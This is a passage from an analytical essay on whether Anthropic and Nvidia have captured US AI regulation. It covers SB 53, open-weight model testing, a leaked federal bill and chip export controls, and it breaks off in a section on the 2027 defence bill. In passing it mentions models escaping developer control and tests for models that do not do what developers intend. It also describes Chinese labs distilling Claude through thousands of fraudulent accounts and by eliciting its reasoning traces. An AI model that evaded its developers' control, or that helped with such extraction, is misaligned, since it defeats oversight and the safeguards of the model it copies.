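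When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would formalise what it and many other frontier labs already did, and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar practices. A suspicious reader will notice that the law therefore added almost nothing to Anthropic's costs. But it also added very little to its rivals' costs if the large ones already had such practices and the small ones were exempt, which makes SB 53 hard to explain as an attempt to raise those costs.

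Amodei's other defence was that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of startups and has no reason to harm its own customers. This is convincing for startups that build products on Claude, but it does not apply to those that train competing models, which are the ones a lab would want to keep out. The investor Reid Hoffman also called Anthropic "one of the good guys" (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025), but his firm has a stake in the company, so his endorsement is weak evidence.

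Kahn replied to Sacks more generally that big restaurant chains find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison shows that a rule can favour large companies without destroying competition. But it makes the AI industry look easier to enter than it is, because training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant. A better argument is that the price of computing power already keeps most companies out of frontier AI, and any company that can pay for a frontier training run can also pay $5 million for compliance.

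### Whether the thresholds will last

A threshold can come to cover smaller companies even if nobody lowers it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that a fixed threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover far more models, including those of firms that may be unable to comply. He estimated that the cost of a given AI capability falls about tenfold in a year. SB 53's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations has this weakness because such a training run gets cheaper as chips improve. Ball preferred to regulate companies instead of individual models. The revenue threshold fits that approach, and its reach grows much more slowly. With inflation at 3% a year, $500 million would still be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years.

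California's legislature could lower the threshold. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, although changing them would take a new law. The burden on companies above the threshold can also grow even if the threshold doesn't change. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 2029, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

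Anthropic is one of the forces pushing for heavier duties. 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) describes a long post that Amodei wrote in December 2026 about his political work. He said that after SB 53 became law, Anthropic had promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and had played a key part in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois. Critics are right to watch what happens to the exemptions as such bills multiply, but a fear that legislators will one day burden startups does not show that the existing law already does.

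### Open-weight models and mandatory testing

The thresholds in SB 53 do little to settle the argument about open-weight models, which became heated in July 2026. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering action against open-source models, including sanctions on Chinese labs that it suspected of distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and others published a letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight models. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 77 signatories. Google and OpenAI added their names the following weekend, but Anthropic did not sign. Quartz reported that Sacks suggested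 Anthropic was using safety as a cover to protect its closed models.

In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good." He conceded that a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models "would protect US AI companies from competition," but said this had never been his goal. Such a ban also would not stop the people he worries about, such as terrorists, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His opposition to a measure that he admitted would benefit his company counts in his favour.

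He asked for mandatory safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed," before release. The tests would look for dangerous skills in biology and hacking, and for signs that a model does not reliably do what its developers intend. He welcomed industry proposals to entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

Unlike the exemption in SB 53, this one depends on what a model can do, regardless of how much money its developer has. A startup that matched Claude at a tenth of the cost would have to pass the same tests as Anthropic. So the rule exempts small developers who pose no threat to Anthropic's business, but not those who do. There is a good safety reason for this, since a model that can design a virus is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. But Amodei cannot use the exemption to answer Sacks, whose complaint is about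 the small companies that reach the frontier.

The content of the tests matters more than their price. A closed lab can put safeguards around a dangerous model by filtering requests, monitoring use and cutting off anyone who misuses it. Amodei wrote that such safeguards are very hard to apply to open-weight models, and that a developer cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. An examiner might check whether a determined user could get a model's help with a biological weapon. A closed model might pass because of its safeguards, while an equally capable open one fails because a user can strip them out. A law that required both to pass would then effectively ban the most capable open-weight models, even though its text treated both kinds alike.

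Amodei replies that nobody should decide this in advance, because tests may show that open-weight models add little risk or that developers can reduce it. He pointed to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular" training methods that might make such models safer. His position is reasonable if an independent body designs the tests, but critics will have much better grounds for suspicion if the large closed labs design them.

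He also admitted that testing would work only if it were global and even the Chinese government took part. Otherwise, an American startup would have to wait for test results while anyone could download an untested Chinese model of similar strength. Sacks's warning about handicapping the United States is most persuasive on this point.

### Where OpenAI and Google stand

Large labs have mostly not wanted safety laws, though one would expect them all to if such laws protected them from competition. In 2024 a California bill called SB 1047 would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest AI companies for a narrow class of advanced models. Large parts of the technology industry fought it hard, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and OpenAI objected that it might slow progress. Newsom vetoed the bill. The following year Anthropic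 was the only major lab to back SB 53, Nolan reported. OpenAI and Google did not support it, even though it mainly required them to publish their safety plans.

Google could absorb a fixed compliance cost at least as easily as Anthropic, so its lack of enthusiasm counts against the theory that such laws protect big companies from competition. Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, noted that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition in recent decades," although they have often exploited existing rules. Anthropic could still be an exception, because a company can gain from a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself, even if the industry as a whole doesn't profit. Anyone making that argument should explain which of Anthropic's large rivals a law like SB 53 would hurt, and how.

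Amodei's December post provides part of the evidence that Carpenter's standard of proof requires, because it shows deliberate and sustained effort. According to 华尔街见闻, Amodei judged in 2024 that SB 1047 would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and phoned the governor. One critic on social media asked why the head of a private AI company should be designing American law. That is a fair question even if Amodei's motives are pure, since voters did not choose him and cannot remove him. But the objection does not show that the resulting laws moved away from the public interest, which Carpenter's standard also requires.

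### The leaked bill and the opposite complaint

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft's loudest critics were safety advocates who thought it far too weak, whereas if Sacks were right, one would expect it to contain severe requirements that only a rich company could meet.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) set out the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need a federal court order. Outside evaluators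 would check the labs' models and report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. A lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, identified several ways in which Anthropic's version was weaker:

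- Evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no official standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.
- The court would weigh the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer and users, but the draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale. It would also owe no deference to Commerce or to the evaluators.
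- The draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, as the FRONTIER Act would. But it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode concluded that blocking a dangerous model would probably become harder than under existing law.
- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would need another act of Congress.

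Hashim did say the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that carry out AI research. The critics did not consider the FRONTIER Act ideal either. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) had called the June draft it was based on the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

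The draft also seemed inconsistent with what Anthropic had said in public. In June the company had called for binding rules and said state laws should stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the October text translated that proposal into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. He promised to revise the wording on state laws, which he called "not precise enough." Amodei later took responsibility for the mistakes and said he had never read the draft because it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill. Mowshowitz (2026) was unimpressed, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept.

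Safety advocates and Sacks cannot both be right about this draft. A cheap audit from a self-certified evaluator would do little to keep startups out, because they can buy one too. The draft looks much more like Carpenter's corrosive capture. Hashim thought it showed that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns, and that the company was trying to protect itself from the government after the executive branch had recently targeted it. That explanation fits the draft's many limits on Commerce better than a plan to crush small competitors does.

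The reaction also complicates a popular theory of AI regulation. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that bans on Sunday alcohol sales had two sets of supporters, Baptists who believed in them and bootleggers who profited from them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has cast AI safety advocates as the Baptists, and critics like Sacks would cast Anthropic as the bootlegger. But safety advocates denounced Anthropic's bill in October.

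### Safety as a way to avoid oversight

Academic work on the AI industry has tended to share the safety advocates' worry. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study based on 17 expert interviews, found that the experts mainly feared capture would produce weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that favoured some policy goals too heavily. They most often described companies exerting influence by setting the agenda (15 interviews) and by direct advocacy (13). Academic capture came up in 10.

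Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety technology can have an ulterior function, which is to shape how the law applies to the company using it. Companies present encryption, synthetic data, evaluations and alignment techniques (methods of making models behave as intended) as solutions to problems of privacy, fairness and safety. A developer that trains on synthetic data, for instance, might also argue that it holds no personal information and that privacy law therefore barely applies to its model. A lab that has published its own safety tests can suggest that legislators adopt those instead of writing harder ones. SB 53 can be read this way, since Anthropic says it turned existing practice into law. Such a rule can still be useful, because a company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive.

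*AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), by the philosopher Thomas Metcalf, gives reasons to expect capture of one kind or the other. As Dickinson summarises the argument, AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Ball adds that capture does not require corruption. Officials who deal with a difficult technical subject come to rely on the people who understand it, most of whom work for the companies. Anthropic's draft would have made this problem worse, because Commerce would have had to prove in court that a model was dangerous, against the developer that knew it best and with help from an evaluator the developer might be paying.

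## The labs' own case for export controls

Since March 2025, Anthropic has repeatedly asked the US government to tighten export controls on chips, and it has objected when the government loosened them. Its position on chips is clearer than on safety rules for AI models, where its critics disagree about whether the company wants too much regulation or too little.

Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have good researchers and plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips, so limiting their chips limits the models they can build. It expects the country that leads in AI to shape how the world uses the technology, and wants that country to be a democracy. It also thinks an American lead of one to two years would give labs time for safety work that they would skip in a close race.

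### Why Anthropic concentrates on chips

The argument starts from scaling laws, the observation that a model's performance improves predictably with its size, the amount of training data and the compute used to train it. In its comment on the Diffusion Rule, Anthropic noted that the compute used for notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. Developers also need chips to serve customers after training, and the newer "reasoning" models give better answers when they use more compute on each one.

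In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, said that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. But he called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. The US government can do nothing about China's power stations or universities, but it has some control over chips because American companies design the best ones, and American and allied companies make the most advanced equipment for manufacturing them.

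Anthropic expected the effect of the controls to grow over time. A fixed limit holds Chinese buyers at one level of performance while everyone else's chips keep improving. By 2027, Anthropic told the Commerce Department, training a model on older, permitted chips could cost ten times as much as on current ones. If chips double in power every two years, as Anthropic assumed, the gap after $t$ years is

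$$2^{t/2}$$

which reaches ten after about 6.6 years. Nvidia's A100, one of the chips that the first controls covered, dates from 2020, so the estimate is about right for a buyer stuck at that level. But it assumes that China's own chips do not improve and that Washington never raises the limit, and Washington has since opened the way to sales of the H200.

A common objection to export controls is that a scarcity of chips will push Chinese labs to find more efficient methods. In *2028* (2026), its paper on competition with China, Anthropic answers that finding such methods also takes compute, because researchers discover them by running experiments. If an American lab has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, and learns from its extra experiments how to get twice as much out of each chip, its real advantage is twentyfold. This is plausible, but methods spread much more easily than chips.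 Once a lab publishes a technique, or a researcher who knows it changes jobs, other labs can get the same gain.

### What a lead would buy

Anthropic fears what the Chinese government would do with the best models. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove that need. It also says that China's military already buys commercial AI systems, and that a government could deploy a model with a new military capability within weeks.

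A lead would not prevent all of this. By Anthropic's own account, China already uses AI to censor speech and monitor minorities, and models a year or two behind the best would let it do more of both. But a lead does determine who gets a dangerous capability first, as Dwarkesh Patel argued to Huang about Mythos Preview. The makers of the Firefox browser, who had early access to that model, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

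Anthropic thinks that tighter controls and a crackdown on copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It cites an estimate that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. A rough calculation shows how such a gap might translate into time. If American labs increase their training compute fivefold each year, the rate that Anthropic took from Epoch AI, they passed China's present level

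$$\frac{\ln 11}{\ln 5} \approx 1.5$$

years ago. That is 18 months, the middle of Anthropic's range. The calculation ignores differences in method and treats each country as a single lab, so it shows only that the range is not absurd. In May 2026 Anthropic put the actual lead at "at least several months."

The link between a lead and safety is the least developed part of the case. Jordan Schneider, interviewing Dario Amodei for ChinaTalk, asked how someone who had warned about an AI race could support export controls. Amodei replied that the two did not conflict. If the countries were evenly matched, he said, each would have such strong economic and military reasons to continue that only very strong evidence of danger could stop them. In *2028*, Anthropic adds that labs in a close race would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and that governments would hesitate to require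 testing.

But Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and Google, and the three would still be racing each other if every Chinese lab closed. An 18-month lead over China would let American labs slow down but wouldn't make them do so. None of the policies Anthropic requests in *2028* would require an American lab to use that lead to work on safety. Elsewhere, Anthropic asks for mandatory testing, and its safety argument for chip controls depends heavily on getting it.

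The argument also depends on how China would respond to being kept behind. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay proposing measures that would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years, as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). He also wrote that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the state-run newspaper that these two positions were contradictory and that Anthropic's motives were commercial. Beijing has its own interest in that conclusion, but the positions are in tension, because a country that is behind has less reason to accept a slowdown that would make its position permanent. Anthropic instead expects China to negotiate more seriously when the United States has a large advantage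 to bargain with.

### What Anthropic has asked for

Anthropic has asked for stricter export controls over time. In its early requests, sent to the White House on 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) mostly sought to close gaps in the Biden administration's rules. By July 2026, Amodei wanted an end to American chip sales to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026).

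| Request | Date | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Control the H20 | March 2025 | Deny China a chip well suited to running models and to newer training methods |
| Agreements with countries at high risk of smuggling | March 2025 | Make a country align its export controls with America's, and keep its companies from working with China's military, before it hosts more than 50,000 chips from US companies |
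| Lower the licence-free threshold of about 1,700 H100s | March 2025 | Make more orders from middle-tier countries subject to review |
| More money for BIS | March 2025 | Pay for more monitoring and enforcement |
| Controls on some model weights | March 2025 | Keep adversaries from acquiring the trained parameters of powerful models |
| No H200-class chips for China | December 2025 | Hold China's legal purchases well below the Blackwell generation |
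| Wider controls on chipmaking equipment | December 2025 | Deny Chinese factories the foreign tools, parts and servicing they need to make advanced chips |
| Controls on remote access to compute | December 2025 | Stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they cannot import |
| Limits on Chinese companies' access to frontier models | December 2025 | Make other American labs refuse customers that Anthropic already refuses |
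| A law stating that distillation attacks are illegal | May 2026 | Help the government punish companies that copy American models |

Orders below the threshold did not count towards a country's cap, so thirty shell companies that each ordered 1,700 H100s could have collected 51,000 chips without a licence. That is more than the number at which Anthropic wanted a formal agreement between governments. Anthropic conceded that a lower threshold would burden legitimate buyers. It did not propose a new figure, but suggested that the government's existing End-User Review Committee balance that burden against the risk of evasion.

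The US restricted H20 exports within weeks, as Anthropic had wanted, but reversed the decision by July. Anthropic objected, explaining that the chip mattered so much, despite its modest processing speed, because of its fast memory. A model has to keep fetching its parameters from memory as it writes an answer, so memory speed often limits how fast it can work. Huawei made chips with more raw computing power, but no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth.

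Remote access is probably the largest gap. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) backs a bill to restrict such access.

Limits on access to models would affect Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. In September 2025, the company stopped serving businesses anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities headquartered in China or other restricted regions. Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic was "putting the national security interest ahead of our near-term profit interest," and that it knew of no other frontier lab with such a strict rule. He then asked Congress and the administration to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry. The request makes sense for national security, since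 Anthropic's rule achieves little if Chinese-owned businesses can move to OpenAI, but it would also make Anthropic's rivals give up the customers that Anthropic had already given up.

### Distillation and its connection to chips

If compute limits what Chinese labs can build, Anthropic has to explain why their models are so close to American ones. It says this is because Chinese labs smuggle or rent restricted chips and distil American models, training their own on the outputs.

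Labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the lab that US officials worry about most, for about 150,000, or roughly 1%.

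Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the Chinese labs went through resellers, one of which managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The labs sent huge numbers of similar prompts about coding, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers, which gave it examples for teaching its own model to reason. It also had Claude grade answers to guide training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

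Other American labs make the same accusation. OpenAI told the House committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs," according to Taipei Times (2026). Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models, as TechInformed noted.

Anthropic argues that much of Chinese labs' progress came from distilling American models, so people are wrong to take it as proof that export controls have failed. It also argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so restricting chips also restricts distillation.

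The second connection is weaker than Anthropic suggests. In distillation, the American lab's chips produce the answers, and the Chinese lab needs chips only to train on those answers. Anthropic says that copying takes a fraction of the time and cost of independent development. A chip shortage therefore limits how much a Chinese lab can distil, but it also makes distilling more attractive than any alternative.

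The first connection makes the case for controls harder to test. Supporters can say the controls are working if Chinese labs fall behind, and blame copying or smuggling if they keep up. Anthropic can solve this problem only by showing how much distillation contributed to particular Chinese models. The number of exchanges does not show this, because 16 million exchanges could help one lab much more than another.

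Critics see commercial protection here because distillation helps Chinese developers make the cheap open-weight models that undercut closed ones. Anthropic's complaint is partly commercial. It wrote in *2028* that distillation lets Chinese labs free-ride on "billions of dollars in US investment." It also objects on safety grounds that copied models are unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards, which is a good reason to worry about them. But an equally capable model without safeguards would be just as dangerous if its developer had copied nothing.

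American labs are also in an awkward position to object to learning from other people's work. Writing for OpenAI, Chris Lehane (2025) asked the White House to preserve the fair use doctrine so that AI companies could train on copyrighted material, and said America would lose the AI race without it. The labs can fairly reply that using thousands of fake accounts is fraud, whatever one thinks of copyright. But that reply supports acting against the fraud, a narrower remedy than banning chip exports.

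### Controls as a benefit to American firms

Anthropic has been open about expecting American companies to gain from its proposals. Its Diffusion Rule comment refers more than once to building data centres "in America and by American firms." Its objection to the H20 reversal ended with the hope that AI would be "developed safely in America, by American companies, reflecting American values and interests." In its post on distillation, Anthropic complained that copying lets foreign labs "close the competitive advantage that export controls are designed to preserve."

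In a less familiar example, Chhabra proposed in his testimony voluntary international standards that would initially urge developers to test their models before release and publish the results. He said this would naturally produce "a stronger preference for transparent American AI models across global allied markets." Anthropic already publishes such results, so the standard would require almost no extra work from it and would help it sell Claude.

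In the good scenario of *2028*, all the leading labs are American, and Chinese AI firms "do not compete for global market share" except in a few autocracies. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* fairly describes Anthropic's position as "a safety argument and a competitive one at the same time." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* complains more broadly that the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China to promote a whole policy agenda, from export controls to less regulation.

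Some of this language probably reflects its audience. Anthropic was writing to an administration that had made American dominance in AI its declared policy, and anyone seeking something from that administration had good reason to talk about dominance. These phrases are not enough to establish whether the company believes its security argument.

The passages about market share go further than the safety argument requires. To keep Beijing from getting a dangerous model first, the United States has to keep Chinese labs behind, which it can do without winning every customer in Brazil or Indonesia. Anthropic answers that Huawei became powerful in telecoms by selling equipment that was cheap and good enough, and that China could gain influence over other countries by supplying their AI in the same way. This is still a security argument, but it is much closer to ordinary trade policy, and a government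 could reject it and still accept the case for limiting China's chips.

### Where OpenAI agrees and where it does not

OpenAI's submission to the White House, dated a week after Anthropic's, was nearly as strict about China. Lehane wanted to keep the existing controls on advanced chips and suggested extending them to chips used for running models at large scale and for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Anthropic had made the same argument about the H20. Lehane also proposed coordinated international bans on Huawei's chips, which Anthropic's submission did not request.

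Anthropic and Lehane disagreed about the rest of the world. Both wanted to keep the Diffusion Rule's three tiers, but Lehane would have moved most countries into the top tier if they committed to using AI democratically. Only countries with a record of letting restricted chips leak to China would have stayed in the middle tier. He also asked the government to abolish national caps on compute, which Anthropic wanted to keep.

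Lehane's case was more openly commercial than Anthropic's. He urged the government to apply "a commercial growth lens" to export policy and to treat the world outside China and its allies as America's total addressable market, the business term for everyone who might buy a product. In June 2025 OpenAI told a congressional working group again that it favoured sorting countries by their commitment to democratic AI, according to Nextgov's *Inside OpenAI’s wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group* (2025).

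OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less sure that the controls would work. "My instinct is that doesn't work," he said in August 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. He thought the government might restrict the wrong thing, or China might build its own chip factories. His view is close to Jensen Huang's and hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had told the White House five months earlier.

OpenAI has since put more effort into increasing America's supply of compute than into reducing China's. Twelve days after Anthropic published *2028*, Lehane (2026) wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress asking for a government reserve of computing power, which he compared to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. He warned about adversaries in the letter but did not mention export controls. Weaker Chinese competitors would benefit OpenAI as well as Anthropic, so that interest cannot explain why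 Anthropic has pressed so much harder for export controls.

Google had a further reason for caution because it rents out computing power as well as building models. In its submission on the White House plan, it asked that new export rules avoid "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers," according to Just Security. The labs therefore disagree mainly about countries other than China. Google has cloud customers in those countries, and OpenAI hopes to find more buyers for its models there.

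## The charge that chip makers have captured export policy

The opposite accusation is that Nvidia, a regulated company, has persuaded the government to loosen the rules that bind it, which would be textbook capture. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has argued this at length. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, she accused Huang of enriching Nvidia for years at the expense of American security, and asked why the government had allowed it.

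Warren listed her evidence in *Warren Opening Statement at Jensen Huang Hearing* (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Huang gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration and another $1 million to dine with him at Mar-a-Lago, and Nvidia pledged $25 million to the new White House ballroom. Trump apparently owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock, and the family company of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seems to hold some too. She said Huang also got a ride to China on Air Force One and a seat at the table when President Xi Jinping visited Washington.

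The donations are weaker evidence of capture than they seem, because Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft each gave $1 million to the same inauguration and did not all want the same chip policy. An official who owns Nvidia shares has a reason to favour Nvidia even if the company never lobbies them. That is a conflict of interest, but it is capture only if the industry's own actions influenced the policy.

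Many Republicans share Warren's view of the sales, though not her view of Trump. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The critics base their case mostly on three decisions from 2025.

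### The return of the H20

The government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Six days later the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published an analysis that found the H20 ran trained models 20% faster than the banned H100, and that Chinese customers had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. These figures come from Sleepy (2026), in *英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎*, a Chinese commentary hostile to Anthropic.

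Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and within a week Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license the chip. Lutnick explained on CNBC that the licences were part of the trade deal over rare-earth magnets and that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. He stressed that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that the sales would deny Huawei a protected home market from which to compete abroad.

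Lutnick's point about addiction is a blunter version of Huang's argument about CUDA. Huang may well have convinced him, but an official who had simply decided to do Nvidia a favour would have used the same argument, since Nvidia had already made it.

The timing is weaker evidence of capture than critics think. Sleepy believes that Anthropic and its allies have campaigned against Nvidia for five years, and notes that the April restriction came 34 days after Anthropic asked the White House for it. If Huang's meeting shows that Nvidia obtained the reversal, Anthropic's letter equally shows that Anthropic obtained the ban. Both companies were pressing the government constantly, so almost any decision would have followed soon after a request from one of them.

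### The H200 and the GAIN AI Act

Huang met Trump in Washington on 3 December 2025 and, separately, Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee (Fortune, 2025). He also spoke that day at CSIS, a foreign policy think tank. According to The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*, he said he supported export controls but that offering Chinese buyers weakened chips would drive them away without slowing Beijing.

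The senators' views differed. Mike Rounds of South Dakota said that Nvidia would love to compete in China again some day, but that its leaders "recognize that export controls are important." John Kennedy of Louisiana skipped the meeting and told reporters that he did not consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on chip sales, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race*.

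Supporters of export controls also had access that week. The day before, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra had asked Congress to keep H200-class chips out of China, testifying at a hearing led by Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican. Two days after the hearing, Ricketts and the Democrat Chris Coons introduced a bill to freeze the existing limits for 30 months, according to Sleepy.

Trump approved H200 sales on 8 December. He wrote on social media that the conditions would protect national security and that the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. He added that Xi had responded positively.

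Allowing H200 sales to China was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales. The H200's total processing performance is nearly seven times the H20's, which is about 2,370. Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025) described the H200 as Nvidia's second-most advanced AI chip. In July, Lutnick had assured the public that China would get only the fourth-best. Nvidia's product range had not changed enough in five months to explain the difference, so either officials had changed their minds about how far behind to keep China, or the earlier limit had never been firm. This is better evidence for the critics than any meeting, because it suggests that the government decided to allow the sale before it found a principle to justify it.

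The GAIN AI Act was dropped in the same few days. Banks and Warren had attached it to the Senate's defence bill, which passed on 9 October. Huang said it would do more harm than Biden's Diffusion Rule, and according to Sleepy, negotiators removed it because Nvidia and the White House objected. Warren says Huang "lobbied hard to kill those provisions" and won. She co-wrote the bill, so she is not neutral, but Sleepy, who has no sympathy for her side, gives much the same explanation.

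Nvidia publicly objected that the act addressed a problem that did not exist, because the company never deprived American customers in order to serve foreign ones. If the act had only required Nvidia to continue that practice, it would have added little more than paperwork. But exporters also had to certify that an export would create no backlog of American orders, and this was probably Nvidia's main concern. An exporter can hardly ever promise that when every buyer is waiting for chips. The act could therefore have worked as an export ban, even though it looked like a queueing rule, so Nvidia had good commercial reason to fight it.

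Of the three decisions, this one comes closest to meeting Carpenter's standard of proof. Nvidia wanted a specific result, worked for it, and got it from legislators who had already voted the other way. But the White House also opposed the act, and negotiators might have dropped it for that reason alone.

### The government's share of the sales

Normally a government loses only some corporate tax when it refuses an export licence, and the officials who decide have no reason to think about that. The 15% share of H20 sales and the 25% charge on the H200 meant that every refusal would visibly cost the government revenue.

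Take a sale of $1 billion on which Nvidia makes a profit of 50% before the charge. At the 21% federal corporate rate, the government would ordinarily collect about $105 million. With a 25% charge it collects the charge plus tax on the smaller profit that remains, which as a share of the sale is

$$0.25 + 0.21 \times (0.50 - 0.25) \approx 0.30$$

or about $300 million. If Nvidia sold the same chips at the same price to a data centre in Texas, the government would get only the $105 million. So when chips are scarce, the Treasury does better if they go to China, which is the opposite of what the controls are for. The H200 rule limits this effect by capping sales to China at half the volume that the seller supplies to American customers.

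The legal form of the 25% charge has also changed. Trump signed a proclamation on 14 January 2026 imposing it as an import duty, according to Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and must pass through an American laboratory before going to China, so the government can tax them on the way in and avoid, at least formally, the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

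The temptation created by Washington's 25% fee is easy to exaggerate. Even if Nvidia won the whole $50 billion Chinese market that Huang describes, the fee would raise $12.5 billion, or about a quarter of one per cent of federal revenue, and officials at Commerce would not keep the money. The fee probably matters more as a political argument, because a president can present the sale as a good deal for taxpayers. It does nothing for security, since paying it does not make a chip less useful to China's armed forces.

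The government's charge on H20 revenue also complicates the story of capture, because Nvidia did not ask for it. Trump told reporters in August 2025 that he had wanted 20% of the revenue and that Huang had bargained him down to 15%. The legal scholar Fred McChesney called this kind of thing "rent extraction", in which politicians threaten a business with a costly rule and then take payment for not applying it. On that reading, Nvidia was paying the government for permission, and the ballroom pledge might have been a similar payment. The public could lose either way, but it is hard to say that a company controls its regulator when the regulator is making it pay.

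### The campaign against the 2027 defence bill

In 2026 the chip makers tried to repeat their success against the GAIN AI Act but faced stronger opposition. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2, according to Sleepy, and in July the Senate added the act to its version of the defence bill.

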